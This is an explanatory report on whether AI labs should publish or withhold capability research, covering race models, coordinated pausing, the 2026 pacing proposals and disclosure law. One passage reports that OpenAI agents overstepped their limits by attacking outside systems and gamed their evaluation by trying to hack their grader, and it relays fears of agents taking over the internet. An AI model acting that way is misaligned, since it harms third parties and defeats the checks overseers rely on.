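In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions make it less likely to win. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

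A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the model gives no risk of disaster if teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a 33% risk if each team knows only its own, and a 42% risk if everyone's capability is public. When capabilities are public, a leading team with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. With less enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. More competitors usually increase the danger. At e = 1 and μ = 2, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 42% to 67% when capabilities are public.

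The team with the highest score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models two states competing to develop a dangerous military technology. A number called decisiveness determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and about 73% if it is 10.

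Public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they learn they are close. In one simulation, public knowledge became riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness rose above about 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research and high near the end of a race.

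The paper's historical example of the danger of private information is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, and the United States, believing it was behind, quickly built its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

In the model, the danger is also greater when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. That seems closer to the situation of AI labs, several of which release powerful models, and it makes sharing safety methods more important. In earlier work cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and others found that a larger lead reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high.

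In both main models, however, a team's underlying capability is fixed before it chooses its safety level, and no team can become more capable by learning a rival's methods. The results therefore concern disclosures of how capable a lab is, such as test scores. A lab could publish its scores and withhold its training methods, and neither model shows how withholding the methods would affect the race.

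Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a deal in which a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard, which in return agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Such a deal can sometimes reduce risk even without anyone to enforce it. A lab that has already published its discoveries has less to offer in such a deal, so withholding them could be useful if the lab is willing to share them later on the right terms.

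### Bostrom on how openness tightens a race

Bostrom's 2017 analysis deals directly with the publication of methods, and much of it supports closing capability research late in a race. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader with close rivals cannot stop for safety work, or adopt safeguards that make its system much less effective, without risking its place. A developer with a large lead could, for a while, accept a safe version that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

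These arguments do not show that closing alone works. Bostrom asked whether openness is good for the world and set aside its advantages to an individual lab, such as easier recruitment. In the worked example, the arguments are reasons why a careful lab's lead matters, but they do not establish whether s is larger than d.

Bostrom argued that the effects of openness depend on what a lab discloses and when. Openness about its goals could build trust, while openness about its capabilities could help governments and the public prepare but might intensify competition. Research done long before anyone can build dangerous AI will probably have spread by then whether or not the lab publishes it, so a lab might publish early and close later. But rivals would then have less reason to trust its promise to share the benefits of AI, and so more reason to rush.

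### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic has made a similar argument about pausing development alone. Its earlier policy implied that it would stop training or deploying models if it could not keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. Anthropic described a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would "set the pace" and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told TIME that making commitments alone made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

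Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It had found it hard to tell whether models had crossed its danger thresholds, which weakened its case that others should act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND, for example, had said that the highest standard of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

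In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund largely accept the argument about collective action, but note that the old commitment was never unconditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They also think the change has drawbacks. An actual pause would have been a credible warning that might have prompted others to act, and companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's may now weaken their own.

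Most of Anthropic's reasoning does not apply to withholding research. In the worked example, a lab that stopped all development would fall behind an active rival by at least 1 unit a month, while a lab that only stopped publishing would fall behind by 0.1 at d = 0.5 and gain ground if d were below 0.4. If Anthropic is right that the least careful developers set the pace, that may even be a reason to keep methods from them. Its worry about losing the ability to do safety research applies only if closing drives away enough researchers or income. Anthropic does not seem to expect this, since the same policy says its public risk reports will omit sensitive details, such as those about its training methods.

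Anthropic has not entirely given up slowing down alone. In November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had disclosed a delay in training. Version 3.0 also committed Anthropic to delay a highly capable model until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, provided it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop such a model. Withholding its methods could make Anthropic more likely to have such a lead, and so to be bound by this commitment. But if its rivals conceal their capabilities, Anthropic may be unable to tell that it is ahead.

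## The case for labs restricting together

If five labs find the same dangerous technique and four keep quiet, anyone can still read about it in the fifth lab's paper. People who want labs to restrict disclosure together accept that a lab can profit by keeping a good training method to itself, but they think a dangerous result will stay secret only if every lab that has it holds it back. They also argue that a careful lab would lose less credit and fewer researchers to rivals that publish if labs withheld together.

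Most proposals for cooperation between labs concern testing models more carefully or developing them more slowly, so their arguments apply only partly to publication.

### When cooperation pays

Askell and colleagues treat responsible development as a collective action problem because they think the usual pressures on companies to make safe products are weak in AI. Customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, regulators may know little more, and many of the people a model harms won't have bought it. Companies could make up for this if each kept its safety spending at an acceptable level while still competing on everything else.

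Whether a company will do so depends on what it expects from its rivals. Suppose a lab thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p. The lab's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if only the rival cooperates, and d if neither does. Askell and colleagues assume that the lab will cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Five conditions make this more likely:

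- **High trust:** the lab is more confident that its rival will cooperate (p is higher).
- **Shared upside:** the lab expects more from mutual cooperation (a is higher).
- **Low exposure:** it loses less if it cooperates and its rival does not (b is higher).
- **Low advantage:** it gains less by failing a rival that cooperates (c is lower).
- **Shared downside:** it expects a worse outcome if nobody cooperates (d is lower).

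Trust alone may not be enough. In the earlier example of two labs deciding whether to test a model carefully, a was 3, b was 1, c was 4 and d was 2, so rushing gained a lab one unit more however much the labs trusted each other. Suppose customers or regulators take 2 units from a lab that rushes while its rival is careful. This lowers c to 2, so a lab does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too.

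Withholding a dangerous result may need less trust. Suppose two labs have both discovered how to make a model much better at cyberattacks, and assume that keeping this secret is worth 4 to each of them. If only one lab publishes, the secret is out, and that lab gains 1 in credit while the other loses 1. If both publish, neither gains anything. With these numbers, each lab does better by withholding if it thinks its rival is more than 25% likely to withhold.

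More labs make this harder, because one paper is enough to reveal the secret. With four rivals who decide independently, the lab should withhold only if each rival is more than about 71% likely to do the same. With nine rivals, the figure is about 86%. Every lab in this example would prefer that nobody published, but each might publish because it doubts the others will withhold. An agreement could therefore work just by making the labs more confident in each other.

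### The five conditions applied to research

Labs can check a promise not to publish more easily than a promise to develop slowly, because everyone can see a published paper. They are less likely to notice a rival privately sharing a result with a partner. Askell and colleagues point out that companies cooperate more easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, since each can retaliate later. Labs will face many decisions about dangerous research, which should help, although retaliation cannot make a published result secret again.

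When labs restrict disclosure together, they all benefit greatly from withholding a method that would help terrorists build a weapon, but much less from withholding an ordinary improvement in training. In the previous section's example, two labs both stopped publishing, and each progressed more slowly without gaining on the other. They would want such an agreement only if they preferred a slower pace or worried about someone else reading their papers.

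A lab usually risks less by withholding research than by slowing down. A lab that pauses while its rivals continue falls further behind every month, whereas one that holds back a single paper loses some credit and can publish as soon as another lab does. An agreement to withhold all capability research would be riskier, since a lab's researchers could leave for a company that lets them publish.

Groups outside the leading labs, such as start-ups and university teams, may have the most to gain from publishing a method that every frontier lab has withheld, because it could establish their reputation. Some would also believe they were doing good, as the Brown students did when they released their own version of GPT-2.

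The last condition, shared downside, requires labs to agree on how bad it would be if everyone published. Askell and colleagues warn that cooperation becomes harder when companies see the risks differently, because a company that sees little danger also sees little reason to hold back. Labs can't easily settle such disagreements safely through discussion, because a lab that shows a dangerous method to four competitors to persuade them reveals it to the people best able to use it.

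The paper's advice on trust therefore creates a difficulty for an agreement to withhold research. Askell and colleagues recommend openness about a company's beliefs, actions and plans, because rivals are more likely to cooperate with a company whose behaviour they can check. But they do not ask for complete openness, and a lab could follow much of their advice without revealing its methods. It could publish its principles for deciding what to release, explain particular decisions and let outsiders visit. They also suggest that companies increase openness in small steps, so that no company gains much by cheating at any one step. Two labs might begin by telling each other only the subjects of the papers they have withheld.

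### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more specific arrangement in their 2023 paper *Coordinated pausing*. It is mainly a scheme for stopping development, but it also restricts publication. Felstead summarises it in five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
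3. Other developers learn of the failure. They too stop developing and deploying similar models and publish no related research.
4. During the pause, investigators analyse the capability, and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose a lab finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If the lab stopped training the model but published the method that produced this ability, a developer outside the scheme could build a similar model during the pause. The ban on related research prevents this, and it applies to every participating developer because any of them might have found the same method.

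The scheme would still require some disclosure within the group. Developers would need to know enough about the failed model to recognise which of their own models are similar and which of their papers are related, and they would learn from even a short notice that the capability is achievable. Only a failed test triggers the scheme, so it would not require anyone to withhold a dangerous method that researchers had thought of but not yet used to train a model.

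Alaga and Schuett considered four versions. In the voluntary version, no developer promises to pause and no law requires it, so the scheme relies on public pressure. Public pressure works poorly for restricting publication, because the public is unlikely to know which papers a lab should hold back. In the contractual version, labs agree to hire a third party to test their models, to tell each other about failures and to pause certain research and development. The contract could define related research in advance, though it would bind only the labs that signed it. Felstead thinks this version carries considerable antitrust risk.

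In the third version, each lab makes a separate agreement with the same auditor and promises to pause certain work if its own model or another developer's model fails. The auditor could see confidential details that the labs would not want to show each other, and could judge which research was related. In the fourth version, laws or regulations require the pause. Unlike the others, this version would cover a developer that refused to join, but only where the law applied.

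Labs have tried parts of such a scheme. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on models that were already public, so a pause after such a test would come too late to keep the model from users. In its charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead notes that the charter does not define "safety-conscious" or "close". To keep the promise, OpenAI would probably have to give its research to the leading project, even if it withheld that research from everyone else.

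### Earlier attempts at a shared norm

Researchers had tried to agree on broader principles before 2023. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 committed their many signatories to avoiding an arms race, but Askell and colleagues describe such commitments as still abstract. In 2019, Askell and colleagues hoped that the staged releases of GPT-2 and GROVER might make it less risky for labs to work together on publication decisions. Other developers briefly followed OpenAI's example but never made an agreement.

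In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and research groups, issued recommendations for publishing research responsibly. It asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work, and labs and conferences to consider those harms when reviewing it. The recommendations were voluntary and did not commit competing labs to withhold the same results. Labs continued to set their own rules, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 and Google DeepMind did with its embargo.

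### The 2026 proposal to slow down

Labs came closer to a common position in 2026, though on the pace of development rather than on research disclosure. That July, the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It said that competitive pressure discouraged any company or country from slowing alone, and 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies eventually signed it.

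The statement appeared around the time of a serious incident at OpenAI. A large group of its AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program grading them. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training.

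Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that the OpenAI incident had convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

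Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now thought that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training processes. Anthropic committed to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.
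2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei proposed slowing gains in capability. He said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and his three-step outline does not ask labs to withhold research. A lab could follow the outline while publishing every method it discovered, and a lab that published nothing could still develop as fast as before. The evaluators might still help with an agreement on disclosure. If they could examine a lab's training processes, they might also be able to confirm that it was not hiding safety findings by labeling them dangerous research.

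Other leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. The most concrete result of the exchange was Altman's statement that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). None of the three leaders specified in his endorsement how much a lab would slow down or how anyone would measure it.

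Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. In August he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). But on 15 September he told a conference in San Francisco that safety was an engineering problem and that companies did not have to trade it against speed. He said they could manage the risks with good testing and not release a product if they couldn't confirm it was safe. He saw no need for new laws (정, 2026, *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"⋯아모데이·젠슨황 엇갈린 해법* ["'Pacing AI' versus 'solving it with technology'"]). Later that week he called in an interview for companies to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*).

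Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so Huang has a commercial interest in fast development. His argument is also incomplete. Withholding an unsafe model protects a company's customers, but it doesn't prevent harm during testing. The OpenAI agents attacked other systems while trying to score well on a test. Better test environments might prevent this, as Huang suggested, but building them takes time, and a lab in a close race may not want to wait.

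In November Amodei published a sequel that focused less on an agreement among companies and more on legislation. It set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how quickly AI systems could improve themselves and control the pace of frontier development more broadly. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, had advocated similar steps.

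None of the five principles restricts publishing research. In the sequel, Amodei favours more disclosure. He wants companies to publish safety techniques, as well as detailed risk analyses that help the public oversee the companies. They could do this and still withhold capability methods, but the 2026 proposals are not evidence that the leading labs have agreed to withhold anything together.

### Are the companies already free to act?

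David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that if they did not, people would know the proposal was an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for the companies' own benefit. Hanley and Rao (2026) similarly call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

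The usual reply to calls for one lab to pause is that this would change which lab was in front but would not create the wider deliberation that was missing. Anthropic had already made this argument, and Downes (2026) repeats it in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay. It is a good answer to the demand that one company stop, but it doesn't excuse a company from taking less drastic precautions. Altman himself said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

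Sacks's challenge is stronger when applied to withholding research, because a lab can do that without anyone's permission and often at a profit. A lab can reasonably say that it needs an agreement only for results that other labs are likely to find and publish. A lab that asked for a general agreement to stop publishing capability research would have to explain why withholding its own was not enough.

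### Can the industry regulate itself?

Dave Karpf thinks Amodei is probably sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first, since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

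He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earned similar salaries from people invested in the company, they would not be independent. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work, Karpf expects they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He thinks the arrangement would resemble the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

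Amodei has a partial answer. He asked governments to require evaluators at other companies, and his November proposals were for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that he also wanted federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause. These are unusual requests from someone who wants the industry to regulate itself. But Karpf's complaint is partly that Amodei favours rules requiring what Anthropic already does, and real laws can also give a company an advantage over its competitors.

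Experience in other industries supports Karpf's point about enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare two self-regulation programmes, one run by US chemical companies and the other by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and helps their operators share good practice. Observers generally consider the nuclear programme more successful. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful penalties.

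Self-regulation of disclosure is especially risky because outsiders can see when a lab releases a new model but not when it suppresses a paper. Labs that agreed to withhold dangerous research could also withhold a study that embarrassed one of them, and nobody outside the group would know. An auditor with access to the withheld papers could reduce this danger, but only if the labs couldn't stop the auditor from publishing objections.

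### What if China does not join?

An agreement among American labs would leave their Chinese competitors free to continue. Amodei accepts that this limits how far democracies can slow down. He wrote, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead over authoritarian countries. If American labs led by nine months, for example, they could slow down by up to nine months in total without falling behind.

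Amodei hopes to relax this limit by negotiation. ABC News describes several possible international agreements, from easier to harder. Governments might ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They might agree to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest option would be a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is weaker on verification, because inspectors can count missile silos more easily than they can measure how quickly a lab improves its algorithms.

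Slowing down uses up the American lead over China, whereas withholding capability methods might extend it if Chinese developers have been learning from American papers. Labs that wanted time for safety work would then have a reason to withhold those methods together, because a longer lead would let them slow down for longer. This would help only if Chinese labs could not quickly find the methods themselves or get them another way. A Chinese lab outside the agreement could also publish whatever it discovered, so the agreement would give little protection against terrorists or criminals. American labs would still have good reason to publish safety findings that Chinese developers could use, since an accident with a Chinese model could harm people everywhere.

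## The case for government-backed rules on disclosure

An agreement among labs binds only the labs that sign it, while a government can make a rule for every lab in its territory, including start-ups that weren't invited to sign. Supporters of government-backed rules want a public authority to decide when labs must withhold research and when they must reveal it. In the United States, the government has much more power to make a lab reveal something than to stop it from publishing.

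### Why a public authority might decide

A legal penalty can make withholding sensible even for a lab that distrusts its rivals. In the earlier example of a method for cyberattacks, a lab with nine rivals had to be very confident in all of them before withholding made sense. A lab could gain at most 1 unit by publishing the method, so if the government fines any lab that publishes it slightly more than that, each lab does better by withholding, whatever it expects the others to do. The labs then don't need a private pact, so they avoid the antitrust risk of making one.

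A public authority also answers to voters and courts, whereas a lab's managers answer mainly to its owners. A lab that decides alone can withhold a merely embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. Officials have less reason to protect a company's reputation, although they may want to hide research that embarrasses the government.

Officials may also know more about the threat than labs do. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the US government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in biological and nuclear defence that no company can match. A lab that finds a way to make a pathogen more dangerous probably can't tell whether a terrorist group is trying to produce it, but an intelligence agency might. An authority that received results from several labs could also notice when some of them had found the same method, without any lab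 having to show it to a competitor.

These advantages depend on the authority having good staff and good security. Reviewers would have to see dangerous research in order to judge it, and their files would attract spies. Reviewers might also delay harmless papers for months, because officials are rarely blamed for papers that never appear. Companies would try to shape the rules. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI published its blueprint in June 2026, while the federal government was still looking for an approach. The blueprint would write state laws on frontier AI into federal law and stop states from making their own. Those state laws mostly require disclosure, so even OpenAI's proposal would not give officials general control over what labs publish.

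### What existing powers can reach

The US government already has several powers it could use on AI companies. The Institute for Law & AI considers export regulations and conditions on federal funding among the more promising for regulating frontier AI. These powers apply much more narrowly to research papers.

**Export controls** require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. The main rules for civilian technology, the Export Administration Regulations, do not cover published information. Technology counts as published if anyone can get it, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website, and pass it on without restriction. The rules also exclude fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics that people ordinarily publish and share widely. This exclusion applies if the researchers intend to publish the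 work and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

Export controls apply more to a lab that keeps its research secret than to one that publishes it. A new training method falls outside the rules if the lab posts it on its website. But a lab that keeps the method secret and emails it to an engineer in another country may need a licence, depending on the country and on whether the method is on the government's control list. Showing the method to a foreign employee in California can also require a licence, because the rules treat this as an export to the employee's country. Export controls could therefore help stop secret research from leaking, but they do little to make labs keep research secret in the first place.

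Export controls generally don't cover published information, but the government has made exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that let a machine make gun parts. It could try to add an exception for dangerous AI methods. However, when the Biden administration added the weights of the most capable closed models to the control list in January 2025, it left out published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

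Other countries may be freer to use export controls on papers. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing a study in the American journal *Science*. The study described how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier received the licence and the paper appeared that June, so the requirement mainly delayed publication.

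**Classification** makes it a crime for people with access to certain information to disclose it. Under the executive order that has governed most classification since 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. They could classify what a lab discovers under a secret defence contract, but ordinarily not a training method that the lab developed with its own money for its own products. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design even if a private citizen works it out without government help. Congress has passed no similar law for AI, and it would be hard to write one as narrow, because training methods have far more civilian uses than hydrogen bomb designs.

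The Invention Secrecy Act applies to private inventors, but only through patent applications, so it doesn't cover a method that a lab keeps as a trade secret instead of patenting.

**Funding conditions** let an agency ask for something in return for its money, such as a chance to review papers. A 1985 presidential directive limits such conditions for federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories. Under it, results should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification if national security requires control. In 1991 a federal judge also struck down a contract clause that would have let the National Institutes of Health stop Stanford University researchers from publishing preliminary results about an artificial heart device. Frontier labs get most of their money from investors and customers, so they could often refuse a grant whose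 conditions they disliked.

**Voluntary pre-publication review** avoids most of these legal problems because researchers can ignore the advice. American physicists used such a system for nuclear papers during the Second World War. In the early 1980s, cryptographers could send papers to the National Security Agency before publication, and the agency could request changes but not require them. An AI version could give labs advice based on classified information. But a researcher who disagreed with the advice could still publish, and that researcher might have the most dangerous paper.

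The current US review scheme covers models, not papers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary review of certain frontier models before their release. In August the government met the major AI companies to settle how the review would work, but it kept the resulting framework private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In a coalition letter the next month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged President Trump to publish it. This secrecy weakens the democratic case for government control, since voters can't judge a rule they haven't seen. A government that reviewed papers could keep them secret and still publish its criteria, its deadlines and the number of papers it had blocked.

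### Why US courts rarely allow a ban on publication

An order that forbids someone to publish is a prior restraint, and US courts treat it with more suspicion than a penalty imposed after publication. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. Justice Potter Stewart, in an influential opinion, wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

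The government did better, at first, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from unclassified documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article about it. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act covered the information regardless of how Morland had got it. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster. He considered a mistaken ruling against the magazine less terrible than a mistaken ruling in its favor, which might contribute to nuclear war.

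The order lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November. The case shows that a judge may block publication when a specific law covers the information and the possible harm is enormous. It also shows that an order against one publisher can become pointless once another publishes the same information.

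The encryption dispute was closer to AI research, because it concerned software with many peaceful uses. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he would need an arms export licence to publish the source code, the version of a program that people write and read. He sued in 1995. The government then moved control of most encryption to the Commerce Department, but still required a licence to post source code online, while allowing people to export the same code printed in a book.

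In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled two to one for Bernstein. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, so the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech. It also found that the rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and didn't let courts review their decisions. The ruling never became a lasting precedent because the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. But another federal appeals court held in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

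A government would have a harder time blocking AI papers than it did blocking encryption software, because an ordinary research paper is more obviously speech than a program is. It would have the best chance with something like step-by-step instructions for making a pathogen, where harm could follow directly from reading the paper. It would have a weaker case against a paper on a better way to train models, because any disaster would come later and depend on what many other people did with the method.

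The First Amendment allows a lab to agree to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review. The government could seek similar promises from labs in exchange for contracts or classified advice, subject to limits on the conditions it can attach. Restricting training may also be legally easier than restricting papers, because running a large computer cluster is less like speech. If so, a compulsory slowdown would be easier to defend in US courts than a compulsory ban on publishing, even though the slowdown would burden the labs far more.

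### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026, is the main agreement between the US government and frontier labs. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

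The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of controls and audits. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack other systems;
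2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and to fix any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditors.

None of the four layers calls for a company to publish research, withhold it or share it with another lab. The reports described in them go to a company's own board. The text makes each company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which is close to the opposite of a joint decision about what to disclose. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

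The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after its AI task force met the six companies. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The public would learn something about a company's plans from its roadmap, but the company could write one without revealing any research.

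The Accord may still lead to rules on disclosure, because the signatories left open the possibility that Congress would make the commitments law. A law could then require the auditors to check what each lab withholds.

### What the law already makes labs reveal

Most existing law on frontier AI pushes labs towards disclosure. Even patent law requires inventors to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. The most important newer rules are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

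California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The RAISE Act, which New York amended to follow SB 53 more closely, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The EU presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

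| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What labs publish | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework similar to California's | A summary of the content used for training |
| What labs report to officials | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use of models | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Serious incidents without undue delay; technical documentation on request |
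| What stays confidential | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security or the public | Similar material | Technical documentation, which officials must protect |

None of these laws makes a lab publish its capability methods. The EU comes closest by letting officials request documentation that includes a model's architecture, number of parameters and training process, and the computing power used. This covers most of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report, but rival labs and the public can't see the documentation.

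California relies more on public reports. A large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects its models' weights and how it handles the dangers of models that only its own staff use. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, so a lab can't use secrecy agreements to silence them.

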